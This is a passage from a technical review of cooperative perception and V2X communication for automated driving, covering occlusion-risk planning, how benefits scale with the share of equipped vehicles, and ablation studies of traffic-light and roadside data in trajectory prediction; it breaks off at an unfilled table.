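Researchers have estimated this chance in several ways. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) reviews a method that simulates a large sample of possible hidden road users and works out which would be dangerous. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) assumes one relevant phantom in each unbroken hidden stretch of lane.

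Zhang's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Efficient and Anticipatory Behavior Planning under Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving*, gives each phantom a probability of appearing. The planner keeps probabilities for everything it cannot observe and picks the action with the best expected result. Zhang warns that a planner that expects a phantom to emerge at every step would drive too cautiously and might never move off. The thesis sets the starting probability to zero for lanes whose traffic must give way to the ego car. This avoids needless braking, but without a message the car has no protection against a hidden driver who fails to give way.

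A planner can also combine the two approaches. Müller, Strohbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Motion Planning for Connected Automated Vehicles at Occluded Intersections With Infrastructure Sensors*, calculate the probability that a plan will take the car out of the set of states from which it can always stay safe, and reject plans whose probability exceeds a chosen limit. If the probability is zero, the worst-case guarantee applies in full.

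The weakness of the probabilistic method is its inputs. A single car has no record of what was in the areas it could not see, so such methods have had to rely on assumptions about unseen road users, as Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation*. The worst-case method needs no estimate of how often vehicles appear, but it delays the car.

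### A report of a vehicle, a report of a clear road, and silence

A message that reports a hidden vehicle helps most when the planner ignores hidden traffic. Suppose a car with such a planner drives at 10 metres per second with a 12-metre view, and a hidden vehicle is on a collision course with it. The vehicle comes into view 0.86 seconds before impact, when the car is 8.6 metres from the crossing point and needs 17.5 metres to stop. If a message reports the vehicle 3 seconds before impact, the car is still 30 metres from the crossing point. It travels 5 metres during its reaction time and can stop in the remaining 25 by braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared.

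A worst-case planner would already have slowed to 2.9 metres per second, so it would have avoided a crash even without the message. The message replaces one phantom with a vehicle of known position and speed, which helps the car decide when to give way. The limit of 2.9 metres per second still applies, because the message does not rule out other hidden vehicles, such as one following the first.

This planner can go faster only if a report shows that the street is clear. Suppose a roadside camera sees 40 metres of empty cross street, and its report is 0.3 seconds old when the ego car reaches its last chance to stop. A vehicle just outside the camera's view, travelling at 14 metres per second, could have moved 14 × 0.3 = 4.2 metres in that time, so the car can count on 35.8 clear metres. It needs 24.5 metres, so it can hold 10 metres per second and save the 2.5 seconds. The report would still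 be enough until it was about 1.1 seconds old.

Nyberg, Gaspar Sánchez and colleagues (2024) use this correction in *Share the Unseen*. Each sender shares the area it found empty, with a time stamp from a common clock, and the receiver shrinks that area by the distance a hidden road user could have moved since. The researchers assume that an area reported as empty really was empty. The section on false messages covers when a car should trust such a report.

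To treat an empty list of detected objects as a report of a clear road, the car also has to know which area the sender could see. Zhang notes that the European sensor-sharing message (CPM) can include this information. Zhang's planner uses such reports to raise or lower a phantom's probability, taking into account the message's age, the area it covers and the reliability of the sender's sensors. It keeps its original estimate for any hidden area that no report covers.

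Silence is much weaker evidence than a report of a clear road. If the car receives no status message from the cross street, the street may be empty, or it may contain a vehicle without a radio. Let *q* be the chance that a vehicle is there before the car listens, and *p* the equipped share, the fraction of vehicles with V2X radios. If the radios never fail, the chance that a vehicle is there despite the silence is:

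q(1 − p) / (1 − pq)

If the chance of a hidden vehicle, *q*, is 10% and the share of vehicles equipped to send messages, *p*, is 20%, silence lowers the chance only to 8.2%. With 90% of vehicles equipped, the chance is still 1.1%. Silence at an equipped share of 20% is as informative as an all-clear from a camera that misses four out of five vehicles. A worst-case planner cannot use silence at all, because a hidden vehicle remains possible as long as any vehicle lacks a radio.

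### How the benefit depends on the equipped share

Suppose each vehicle has a radio with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two vehicles can exchange status messages only if both have one, which happens with probability *p*². *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) assumes that both vehicles are equipped, so on real roads a benefit calculated this way would apply to only a fraction *p*² of encounters.

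A buyer whose ego car already has a radio is more likely to receive a warning, because only the hidden vehicle might lack a radio. The hidden vehicle broadcasts its presence with probability *p*.

With sensor sharing, an onlooker's radio is enough. Suppose *n* onlookers can see the hidden vehicle. Each lacks a radio with probability 1 − p, so all of them lack one with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance that at least one can report the vehicle is therefore:

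1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

At an equipped share of 20% with five onlookers, this is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

| Equipped share | Two given vehicles can exchange status messages | Hidden vehicle announces itself to an equipped ego car | At least one of five onlookers can report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 5% | 23% |
| 20% | 4% | 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 97% |
| 90% | 81% | 90% | Over 99.9% |

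This is why Todisco and colleagues consider sensor sharing less dependent than status messages on the share of vehicles with radios. The difference matters most in the early years of deployment, when that share is low.

The onlooker formula also gives an estimate of the time saved. If all five onlookers can see the whole 24.5 metres of cross street and it is empty, an equipped ego car gets a report of a clear road in 67% of cases, which cuts its average delay from 2.5 seconds to about 0.8 seconds. With status messages alone, the delay would stay at 2.5 seconds. A later section covers whether simulated cars achieve such gains.

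### Testing the independence assumption

Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2025), in *Fusion or Confusion?*, simulated a four-lane motorway with 60 vehicles per kilometre. With good sensors and 30% of vehicles equipped, the ego car was aware of more than 88% of the vehicles up to 300 metres away. With 50% equipped, it was aware of more than 97%. The onlooker formula gives 88% and 98% for six onlookers. This agreement supports the formula's shape but does not test whether vehicles are equipped independently, because the simulation chose the equipped vehicles at random. With noisy sensors, awareness peaked at about 80%, because the ego car could not place many of the reported vehicles within 5 metres of their true position.

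Wang, Xie and colleagues used vehicle movements recorded at four Chinese intersections and on four types of road in the Waymo Open Dataset. They gave each road user a risk score that adds up danger for as long as another road user's view is blocked, with more weight for close and fast encounters, and then averaged the worst tenth of scores. With 25% of vehicles equipped, 85–93% of this risk remained, compared with 65–82% when 50% were equipped.

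These gains look far smaller than the formula suggests, mainly because the score covers everyone on the road, and at an equipped share of 25%, three-quarters of the vehicles cannot receive messages. When vehicles without full V2X equipment could receive messages but not send them, the remaining risk in one Tianjin test fell from 83% to 15%. This is roughly similar to the 24% of hidden vehicles that the formula leaves unreported with five onlookers at that share, although a risk score and a count of vehicles are different measures. *Mitigating Vulnerable Road Users Occlusion Risk Via Collective Perception* (2024), which also used recorded traffic, found that an equipped share of 25% reduced occlusion risk for pedestrians and cyclists by at least 40%, close to the formula's 44% for two onlookers.

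Wang, Xie and colleagues also picked the equipped vehicles by sampling, so their study does not test whether radios are spread evenly. In practice they probably will not be, because a carmaker may fit them to whole model ranges and a taxi company to its whole fleet. Suppose an average of 20% of a city's vehicles have radios, but the share is 40% in half of the districts and zero in the other half. The chance that two vehicles in the same district can exchange status messages rises from 4% to 8%. The chance that at least one of five onlookers can report a hidden vehicle falls from 67% to 46%, because extra radios add little where many vehicles already have them, and the other districts have none. Clustering narrows the advantage of sensor sharing over status messages. A later section gives actual equipped shares.

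Onlookers' views are also correlated, since one truck can block several of them at once. Suppose each of the five has only a 50% chance of seeing the hidden vehicle, and 20% of vehicles are equipped to report it. If their views were independent, the chance of a report would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If one truck blocked either all of them or none, it would be 34%.

*Share the Unseen* simulates a left turn in which a building limits the ego car's view and a passing vehicle hides the same lane from both the ego car and a roadside sensor. Without memory of earlier views, the ego car came to a full stop whether or not it received the sensor's reports. With memory but no sensor reports, it slowed down but didn't stop. With both, it kept its target speed because it could infer that no vehicle had had time to enter the part of the lane that was now hidden.

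Two reports may also come from the same observation. If a server merges reports from many vehicles and sends the result back, a car may receive its own detection and count it as confirmation. To avoid this, Müller and colleagues keep outside reports separate from the car's own detections.

Wang, Xie and colleagues found that about 25% of the risk on a merging lane remained even with every vehicle equipped, because some vehicles were hidden from all the others. Their model shares only what vehicles detect around them. Status messages would fill this gap, since each equipped vehicle can broadcast its own position even when no other vehicle can see it.

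## Tests on recorded traffic: traffic-light data and trajectory prediction

Researchers can use recorded traffic to test whether traffic-light data improves prediction, because a recording shows what each driver did when the light changed. Calculations like those for hidden vehicles depend instead on assumed speeds and probabilities. The researchers usually run an ablation, in which they train one version of a predictor with signal data and another without it, then compare the two on traffic that neither was trained on.

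The results of two such tests seem to conflict. At one intersection in Ann Arbor, Michigan, removing the signal data made the average prediction error nine times as large in one kind of case. On recordings from 28 other intersections, removing the data increased errors by only a few per cent.

### One intersection and one predicted path

*Impact of Traffic Lights on Trajectory Forecasting of Human-driven Vehicles* (Oh and Peng, 2019) used 502,253 samples from 50 cars that drove through the Ann Arbor intersection between March 2015 and July 2017. The cars were part of a large connected-vehicle trial and logged their own position and speed, and those of the vehicle ahead, ten times a second. V2I radios at the intersection supplied the signal states.

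The model imitates a driver by outputting an acceleration at each 0.2-second step. Its inputs are the car's speed and distance to the light over the past 2 seconds, the gap to the lead car, the colour of the light, the time since the light last changed, and the time of day. The software uses the acceleration to move the car forward, updates the inputs and repeats the step until the path is complete. The model covers only cars driving straight on, forecasts only their position along the lane, and gives one path per car.

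Oh and Peng gave the model the light's true colour at every future step, which is equivalent to a perfect countdown. Actuated signals usually cannot provide one, so the results show an upper limit on how much signal data could improve this model.

One recorded car was 13 metres from a red light when the forecast began. The light turned green 0.35 seconds later and the car drove off. A model without data on upcoming signal changes would reasonably predict that the car would stay where it was.

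The researchers trained four versions of the model, with and without the signal and with and without the lead car. The table gives the average position error in metres. The forecasts cover 5 seconds, except in the last row, where they cover 15.

| Light during the forecast | Test snippets | Signal and lead car | Signal only | Lead car only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green throughout | 688 | 1.18 | 0.78 | 1.35 | 1.19 |
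| Red throughout | 1,909 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 1.79 |
| Green to yellow | 68 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 1.26 | 0.82 |
| Yellow to red | 81 | 1.18 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| Red to green | 362 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 2.28 |
| Green to yellow to red (15 s) | 32 | 0.445 | 0.445 | 4.11 | 32.40 |

The last row has the largest gap, 0.445 metres against 4.11, but it covers only 32 snippets. In all of them the light turned red during the forecast, which is when a model without signal data is most likely to be wrong. In one snippet, the model without signal data predicted that the car would cross the intersection, but the driver stopped.

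In the yellow-to-red row, by contrast, the version with both the signal and the lead car had a larger error (1.18 metres) than the version with the lead car alone (0.86 metres). Oh and Peng suggest that lead-car data can hurt because the model needs the lead car's future position, which comes from another forecast with errors of its own. That does not explain why adding the signal increased the error here. The result may be due to chance, since there were only 81 snippets and adding the signal reduced the error in predicted speed (0.37 against 0.53 metres per second).

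Yellow is also when drivers are hardest to predict. A dilemma zone is the stretch of road where a driver can neither stop comfortably nor clear the intersection before red, a concept that *VISTA-DZ* (2026) traces to work from 1960. A model that outputs one path must predict either stopping or crossing. In one recorded trip, Oh and Peng's single-path model predicted a stop, but the driver crossed after the light had turned red. Their version that samples many paths predicted both outcomes.

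One figure in this row is doubtful because the paper lists the same three values for the position errors and the speed errors of the version with neither input. One set is probably a copying mistake.

### A roadside forecast of every vehicle

In *Knowledge-Informed Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction at Signalized Intersections for Infrastructure-to-Everything*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved the predictor from the car to the roadside. In their system, I2XTraj, a roadside unit tracks every vehicle at the intersection, forecasts all their paths together and broadcasts the forecasts. Cars do not have to send anything, and a car can use the forecasts whatever driving software it runs.

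I2XTraj takes the time remaining directly from the traffic light. It converts the time into a number between −1 and 1:

value = sin(t / (T × (1/3)<sup>d</sup>))

Here *t* is the number of seconds left in the current colour, *T* is the longest signal cycle, and *d* is 0 for red, 1 for green and 2 for yellow. With a 120-second cycle, the software divides the time left by 120 for red, by 40 for green and by about 13 for yellow. A green with 30 seconds left becomes sin(30/40), or 0.68, and one with 3 seconds left becomes 0.07. Yin and colleagues chose a sine curve because it is steepest near zero, which should make the model more sensitive just before a change. The effect is mild, since the red-light curve is less than twice as steep at zero as at 120 seconds.

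This formula combines colour and time in a single number. A green with 10 seconds left and a red with 30 seconds left both give 0.25. The network can still distinguish them because it receives 5 seconds of past values, and the value for a green light falls three times as fast as the value for a red.

The researchers trained and tested the model on V2X-Seq, a dataset of real traffic recorded from roadside sensors and vehicles, which the next section describes. The model observed 5 seconds of movement and forecast the next 5. The scores use the best of six predictions:

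| | With signal data | Without signal data |
|---|---|---|
| All vehicles: average error | 0.52 m | 0.55 m |
| All vehicles: final error | 1.12 m | 1.21 m |
| All vehicles: miss rate | 17% | 18% |
| One target vehicle: average error | 0.76 m | 0.78 m |
| One target vehicle: final error | 1.49 m | 1.53 m |
| One target vehicle: miss rate | 23% | 24% |

Signal data cut the distance errors by 2.6% to 7.4%, or 2 to 9 centimetres. Removing the map had a similarly small effect. Yin and colleagues say the effect of signals is hard to measure, but they show individual cases where it was clear. In one, the model predicted that a slow car would speed up to cross before the green ended. In another, it predicted that a driver would start to move in the last second of red.

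They also tested late and missing data. When they randomly deleted half of the vehicles' past positions, the average error for all vehicles rose from 0.52 to 0.60 metres, and the miss rate for a single target rose from 23% to 32%. Delay did more damage to the average error:

| Delay | All vehicles: average error | All vehicles: final error | One target: average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.52 m | 1.12 m | 0.76 m |
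| 100 ms | 0.55 m | 1.10 m | 0.84 m |
| 300 ms | 0.71 m | 1.14 m | 1.15 m |
| 400 ms | 0.82 m | 1.19 m | 1.36 m |
| 500 ms | 0.95 m | 1.26 m | 1.87 m |

Yin and colleagues consider the forecasts reliable up to a delay of 400 milliseconds. The final error supports this, but at that delay the average error for all vehicles had risen by 58%. If the average error grows much faster than the final error, most of the added error must be in the earlier part of the forecast, which a planner needs first when deciding whether to brake.

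A delay of 100 milliseconds raised the average error for all vehicles to 0.55 metres, the same error as removing the signal data. The model takes 112 milliseconds to run, so this delay alone could cancel the gain from signal data on this measure. The tests delayed or deleted the vehicle data and the forecasts, so they do not show what happens when only the signal messages arrive late.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar ablation in *V2X-RECT*, using the part of V2X-Seq that combines vehicle and roadside recordings. Their predictor also encodes the time remaining on the signal. Removing the signal data raised the average error from 0.53 to 0.58 metres, the final error from 0.80 to 0.85 metres and the miss rate from 9% to 10%. Removing the module that relates each vehicle's past movement to the signal raised the average error much more, from 0.53 to 0.68 metres. But that module also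 processes the past movement itself, so the larger increase does not isolate the signal's effect.

### What datasets do when the light is unknown

Most recordings of traffic come from the sensors of a single car, and many contain no traffic-light data. *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* (2022) compares five widely used datasets, of which only those from Lyft and Waymo record the state of traffic lights.

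*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which introduced the Waymo dataset, tested a simple neural network that observed 1 second of movement and forecast the next 8 seconds. Adding traffic-light states to a version that already had the map and the interactions between road users cut the average error for vehicles from 1.36 to 1.34 metres, measured on the best of six predicted paths.

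That test provides little evidence about complete signal data, because most of the states were missing. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*, found that 71.7% of the states in the dataset were missing or unknown. The car's cameras read the lights that face its own approach, so the lights for other approaches are usually missing. The dataset gives a position for some signals but marks their state as unknown, and it gives neither a position nor a state for others. Some recorded states are also wrong. In one scene, several vehicles cross the stop line at speed while their light is recorded as red.

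A predictor trained on such data has to work with the gaps or with an inferred colour. The nuPlan benchmark, as the section on traffic-light states described, infers colours from vehicle movement. Yan and colleagues did the same for the Waymo data in four steps:

1. They located intersections by finding lanes that split or merge.
2. For each movement, they estimated the colour from the speed and acceleration of vehicles near the stop line.
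3. They compared these estimates with the combinations of greens that American signal controllers allow, and chose the closest match. A typical four-way intersection has ten.
4. They removed changes that were too brief to be real and added 2 seconds of yellow at the end of each green.

In a simulation of a real Ann Arbor intersection, where the true traffic-light colours were known, the method was right 96–98% of the time. On the real recordings, the share of scenes in which a vehicle appeared to run a red light fell from 15.7% to 2.9%. This drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because the colours come partly from the same vehicle movements that the researchers used to test them.

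The method estimates the filled-in colour at each moment from vehicle movement up to 1 second before and after it, so the colour at the start of a forecast can contain information about the movement that the predictor is supposed to forecast. An ablation using these colours could therefore exaggerate the value of signal data. The 2-second yellow is also an approximation (the simulation used 3 seconds), so the data would be a poor basis for testing countdowns.

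### Why the gains differ so much

The ablations differ in several ways at once. The table gives average position errors for vehicles. For Oh and Peng's 5-second cases, it combines the first five rows of their results, weighted by number of snippets, and uses the versions that include the lead car.

| Test | Past observed | Forecast | Paths scored | With signal data | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
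| Oh and Peng, green to yellow to red | 2 s | 15 s | 1 | 0.445 m | 4.11 m |
| Oh and Peng, 5-second cases combined | 2 s | 5 s | 1 | 0.42 m | 0.61 m |
| Yin and colleagues, all vehicles | 5 s | 5 s | Best of 6 | 0.52 m | 0.55 m |
| Kong and colleagues | 5 s | 5 s | Best of 6 | 0.53 m | 0.58 m |
| Waymo dataset | 1 s | 8 s | Best of 6 | 1.34 m | 1.36 m |

Much of the disagreement comes from the length of the forecast. At 5 seconds, removing the signal data raised Oh and Peng's error by 44%, not 800%. Suppose a van is driving at 12 metres per second towards a green light 60 metres away. The light turns yellow after 2 seconds, and the driver reacts 1 second later, braking at 3 metres per second squared and stopping at the line. A constant-speed prediction has an average error of 0.8 metres over 5 seconds. Over 15 seconds, the average error is about 41 metres, because the predicted van keeps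 driving after the real one has stopped. *Motion Perceiver* (2023), which tested map and signal data together on the Waymo recordings, also found that they helped more at later forecast times.

That still leaves a gap between 44% and the 6–9% increases in average error for the two V2X-Seq results in the table. Part of this gap probably comes from scoring only the best of six paths, the weakness shown by the van example in the first section. Kong and colleagues show a similar case, in which some of the paths predicted for a car facing a red light stopped while others drove on.

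The results of Yin and colleagues contain some evidence for this explanation. When the model predicts a single target vehicle, its six paths can easily include both stopping and continuing. When it predicts all vehicles together, each of the six predictions covers the whole scene, and the score uses the one that fits all the vehicles best. Six predictions cannot cover every combination of stopping and continuing, so signal data should help more in this case. It cut the final error by 7.4% for all vehicles, compared with 2.6% for one target. The two scores cover different sets of vehicles, so this comparison suggests that the explanation is right but does not test it cleanly.

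The best-of-six score cannot fully explain why adding signal states helped so little. The Waymo paper points out that the minimum average error "artificially improves" as a model makes more predictions, and it also reports a score that penalises confident wrong paths. Adding signal states raised that score only from 0.22 to 0.23 (higher is better). But most of the states were missing, so neither score could have shown much effect.

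Nearby vehicles can also indicate a traffic light's colour. When there was no lead car, removing the signal data from Oh and Peng's model raised its combined 5-second error from 0.31 to 1.67 metres. With a lead car, the error rose only from 0.42 to 0.61 metres, so the lead car seems to have supplied much of the same information. However, Oh and Peng forecast the lead car with a model that uses signal data. If they also did so for the version without signal data, that version received some signal information indirectly.

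The Waymo results do not show the same substitution. Signal states cut the error by 0.02 metres whether or not the network had data on interactions between road users. If the interaction data were substituting for signal states, adding those states should have helped more when the network lacked that data. Again, the missing signal states make this weak evidence.

A longer history could have a similar effect, since 5 seconds of slowing already indicates that a car is about to stop. V2X-Seq predictors got 5 seconds of history, while Oh and Peng's got 2. None of these tests varied only the length of history, so its contribution is unknown.

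In Oh and Peng's 5-second forecasts, signal data helped more when the light stayed the same than when it changed. It cut the error by 0.21 metres in the 84% of snippets where the light stayed the same, against 0.08 metres in the rest. Most of the steady snippets were at a red light, where knowing the colour helps the model predict that the car will stop or stay stopped. These figures do not support the idea that averaging over moments when no light changes dilutes the benefit, but it could still do so in V2X-Seq if many of its vehicles are far from the stop line or have already crossed it.

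Oh and Peng's task is also narrower, since they forecast only how far a car travels along its lane, which is what a light mostly affects. The other predictors must also predict whether a vehicle will turn and which path it will follow, and signal data may not fix their errors there.

### Counting red lights run

Distance scores can hide errors that matter at a traffic light. A predicted car that stops 2 metres past the stop line has a small position error, but it has run a red light. *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics* (2025) therefore counts red-light violations, stops in the middle of the intersection and near-collisions.

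A predictor can receive the state of the traffic light and still use it poorly. *IntTrajSim* (2025), which receives this data, had trouble learning to stop at red on one approach. *A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections* (Ranjan, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a new model, Enactor, which also receives the light's colour. Each model controlled every vehicle at a simulated intersection for 4,000 seconds. Enactor's vehicles ran 5 red lights, and IntTrajSim's ran 169 or 175, depending on how the researchers processed its output.

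Enactor's predictions feed back into its input, so small errors can accumulate, as they would not in a single 5-second forecast. In a further ablation, the position of the lead car's rear bumper had the largest effect on the safety scores, because the model uses it to predict where a car in the queue has to stop. The light indicates that a car should stop, but a car at the back of a queue stops well short of the line. Ranjan and colleagues ran this comparison on simulated traffic. On real recordings, they compared Enactor only with a constant-speed baseline, which it beat at 2, 5 and 10 seconds.

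### Colour or countdown

None of these ablations tests the colour of the light separately from the time until it changes. Oh and Peng removed both together. Yin and colleagues and Kong and colleagues combine colour and time in one formula and removed its whole output. Ranjan and colleagues gave Enactor the colour without a countdown and did not test a version with one.

A car can often see a traffic light's colour with its own camera, but it needs a SPaT message or an estimate to know how long until the light changes. If nearly all the improvement in prediction comes from the colour, V2X messages add little when the car has a clear view of the light.

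A rough estimate from Oh and Peng's results is that, across the 5-second cases, 93% of the total error reduction came from snippets in which the light never changed, or 80% for the versions without the lead car. A countdown could still have helped in those snippets by confirming that the light would not change, but most of the improvement probably came from knowing the current colour.

In the 15-second case, by contrast, the light was green at the start of all 32 snippets, so the model could not have predicted the change to red from the colour alone. The gain must have come largely from the timing. A countdown therefore seems most useful when the forecast is long enough to include the next change and that change has not yet begun.

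A camera can detect that a light has turned yellow. *Driver Behavior Estimation at Signalized Intersections Using a Physics-Constrained Decision-Conditioned Autoregressive Transformer* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers triggered the yellow based on the car's precisely measured position. From a single observation at that moment, their model predicted whether the driver would stop and how the car would then move, with an average distance error of 0.62 metres. The model needed no advance warning, but it could not make this forecast until the yellow began. A countdown could let a predictor allow for the change several seconds earlier.

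A direct test would train the same predictor three times: with no signal data, with the colour only, and with the colour and the countdown. *SinD 2.0* (2026), a dataset of drone recordings from intersections in several cities, could support this test because it matches the signal's phase and timing to each road user's position. The score would have to account for the probability of each path, as Brier-minFDE does. At actuated signals, the countdown should be the range that a SPaT message would have given at the time, not the recorded moment of change, which no car could have known in advance.

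## Tests on recorded traffic: shared views of hidden vehicles

Recorded traffic can also show whether a second viewpoint improves prediction, but only if the recording includes one. Most recordings come from a single car. *V2X-Seq* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presented the first large real-world dataset that follows the same traffic over time from both a car and roadside sensors. Two of the tests in the previous section used its traffic-light data.

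The forecasting part of V2X-Seq uses 672 hours of recordings at 28 intersections in Beijing, half from cars and half from the roadside. It contains 10-second scenes: 80,000 from a car alone, 80,000 from the roadside alone, and about 50,000 in which both recorded the same intersection at the same time. A predictor receives the first 5 seconds of each scene and forecasts the next 5.

### Joining two tracks of one van

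Suppose a van crosses an intersection while a truck hides it from the ego car for two seconds. A roadside lidar detects the van throughout. Each side has a track of the van, meaning a list of its positions over time. The software combines the two tracks in five steps:

1. It converts the roadside positions into the ego car's coordinates, which requires an accurate position and heading for both.
2. It shifts the roadside track to the times of the car's own measurements, usually by interpolating between roadside measurements.
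3. It decides which roadside track belongs to which of the car's tracks. Most systems use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost, such as distance.
4. It fills the two-second gap with roadside positions, and adds roadside tracks that have no partner as new vehicles.
5. It passes the combined tracks and the map to the predictor.

The fourth step can make the input worse. If the van travels at 10 metres per second and its position is measured every tenth of a second, it moves 1 metre between measurements. But suppose the roadside sensors place it 0.8 metres further along the road than the car does. When the combined track switches from the car's positions to the roadside ones, the van appears to move 1.8 metres in a tenth of a second, or 18 metres per second. A predictor that assumed this speed for the next 5 seconds would place the van about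 40 metres too far ahead.

*CoPAD* (Wu, Qiao and Zhang, 2025) reduces such jumps with a Kalman filter, which combines each measurement with the position expected from the vehicle's earlier motion. To save computing time, it matches tracks only at the first and last moments of the 5-second history.

Matching also fails when a tracker loses a vehicle and records it as a new one, or merges two neighbouring vehicles into one track. Kong and colleagues use the second view to find both errors. If one of the car's tracks matches two roadside tracks that overlap in time, the car's tracker has probably merged two vehicles, so the software splits the track. If the two roadside tracks never overlap, the roadside tracker has probably broken one vehicle's track in two, so the software joins them. Removing this correction raised their average error on V2X-Seq from 0.53 to 0.58 metres, as much as removing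 the traffic-light data did.

Tracks can also come from status messages. *Using V2X-Information for Trajectory Prediction at Urban Intersections* (2024) proposes a service that predicts the paths of road users outside a car's sensor view from the positions they have broadcast. The service needs only a roadside radio, not a camera or lidar.

### How much the roadside has to send

V2X-Seq also includes a tracking test, in which the software must locate vehicles and keep their identities straight but does not forecast. The score, multi-object tracking accuracy, starts at 100% and falls with each missed vehicle, false detection and swapped identity. Yu and colleagues compared the three levels of sharing, using lidar data:

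| What the roadside sends | Data per second | Accuracy with no delay | Accuracy with 200 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 39.3% | |
| List of detected objects | 3.3 kB | 53.2% | 50.3% |
| Features | 620 kB | 54.8% | 48.4% |
| Features and their rate of change | 1,200 kB | 54.8% | 52.3% |
| Raw lidar data | 13,000 kB | 56.0% | 51.3% |

With no delay, the object list gave 83% of the gain from raw data and used about one four-thousandth of the bandwidth. A delay of 200 milliseconds, in which a vehicle at 14 metres per second moves 2.8 metres, cost plain features 6.4 points and left them behind the object list. The fourth row is the researchers' own method, FF-Tracking. The roadside sends its features F<sub>0</sub> together with an estimate F<sub>1</sub> of how fast they are changing, and the car calculates what the features should look like *t* seconds later:

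F(t) = F<sub>0</sub> + t × F<sub>1</sub>

This cut the loss to 2.5 points but doubled the data.

Sharing helps so much here partly because the test counts every vehicle that either the car or the roadside recorded, so a car working alone loses points for each vehicle that only the roadside detected. *FFBL-Coop* (2026), a newer tracking method, shows an example from V2X-Seq in which the roadside sensors detected cars near a crosswalk that were missing from the car's own output.

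### Live tracks or extra training data

In the forecasting test, Yu and colleagues used two predictors designed for a single car's data, TNT and the newer HiVT. They trained each in three ways. The first version used only the car's tracks. The second also received live roadside tracks. The third trained on the 80,000 roadside scenes, then on the car's data, and received nothing from the roadside when making its forecasts, as in a car without a radio. All scores use the best of six paths:

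| Predictor | Roadside data | Average error | Final error | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNT | None | 12.01 m | 24.15 m | 84% |
| TNT | Live tracks | 8.27 m | 17.25 m | 76% |
| TNT | Training only | 4.36 m | 9.23 m | 62% |
| HiVT | None | 1.55 m | 2.59 m | 36% |
| HiVT | Live tracks | 1.27 m | 2.36 m | 35% |
| HiVT | Training only | 1.52 m | 2.27 m | 30% |

For TNT, extra training removed about twice as much error as live sharing did. TNT's errors without roadside data were so large that the model had probably learned too little from the car's scenes. If the researchers' data split applied to those scenes, only about 25,000 were available for training, and adding the roadside scenes roughly quadrupled that number.

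TNT's score of 4.36 metres is for the version without a radio, and its live-sharing score is 8.27. Quoting 4.36 as a live-sharing result would attribute to the radio a gain that came from training.

Live roadside tracks cut HiVT's average error by 0.28 metres and its final error by 0.23 metres. The two reductions are similar, as one would expect if the tracks mainly corrected the vehicle's position and speed at the start of the forecast. Training on roadside scenes hardly changed the average error but cut the final error by 0.32 metres and the miss rate by 6 points, which suggests the model learned where drivers tend to end up. A carmaker could get the gain from training by collecting data, without installing any radios.

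These results do not show how much live tracks would add for a model that already had the extra training, because none of the versions combined the two. *Learning Cooperative Trajectory Representations for Motion Forecasting* (Ruan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) provides partial evidence. It trained a newer predictor, with and without live tracks, on increasingly large parts of V2X-Seq. Both versions improved with more data, and the advantage of live sharing grew, so more data of this kind did not make live sharing redundant. However, the version with live tracks was also trained to forecast the roadside's tracks, so it had more examples to learn from. A clean test would train two predictors on the same scenes, including the roadside ones, and give live data to only one of them.

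The gain from training on roadside scenes may also be smaller in other cities. Those scenes come from the same 28 intersections as the test scenes, so the model could learn the habits of drivers there.

### V2X-Graph: sharing past tracks

Ruan and colleagues' predictor, V2X-Graph, receives lists of detected objects, which form tracks, just as HiVT does with live sharing. Unlike HiVT, it doesn't splice the tracks into one but feeds both to a neural network.

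The network avoids the false jump in the van example by recording motion as the change in position between measurements. If the roadside consistently places the van 0.8 metres too far along, each step is still 1 metre. The network also estimates which tracks from the two views belong to the same vehicle. For training, software generates the correct matches by pairing vehicle outlines that overlap at each moment, then discarding pairs that last too briefly. The car combines the motion of matched tracks and treats the remaining tracks as other road users that may influence the vehicle.

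The researchers compared splicing with their method on V2X-Seq:

| Predictor | Roadside data | Average error | Final error | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseTNT | None | 1.71 m | 2.43 m | 27% |
| DenseTNT | Spliced tracks | 1.84 m | 2.56 m | 28% |
| V2X-Graph | None | 1.16 m | 2.04 m | 30% |
| V2X-Graph | Spliced tracks | 1.12 m | 1.98 m | 30% |
| V2X-Graph | Both tracks kept | 1.05 m | 1.79 m | 25% |

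Sharing made DenseTNT worse on all three scores, which Ruan and colleagues attribute to errors from splicing the tracks. Using spliced tracks cut V2X-Graph's average error by 3%, while keeping both tracks cut it by 9%.

Matching tracks also reduced the error. In a test with a smaller version of the model, linking every track to every other track, about 14,000 links per scene, gave an average error of 1.04 metres, against 1.06 with no shared data. Linking only the matched tracks, about 175 per scene, lowered it to 0.95. *Conformal Trajectory Prediction with Multi-View Data Integration in Cooperative Driving* (2024) instead leaves out explicit matching and lets the network learn which tracks to attend to, which simplifies training. Kong and colleagues list its average error as 1.19 metres, against 1.17 for an earlier V2X-Graph result, but its final error and miss rate were slightly lower. The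 two approaches were therefore about equal at that stage, though V2X-Graph later scored better, at 1.05 metres.

Ruan and colleagues also released V2X-Traj, a smaller dataset of 10,102 scenes from 28 Beijing intersections. Each scene contains tracks from two self-driving cars and the roadside, so it can compare V2V with V2I sharing. The average errors, for a 4-second forecast, were:

| Predictor | Car only | With second car | With roadside | With both |
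|---|---|---|---|---|
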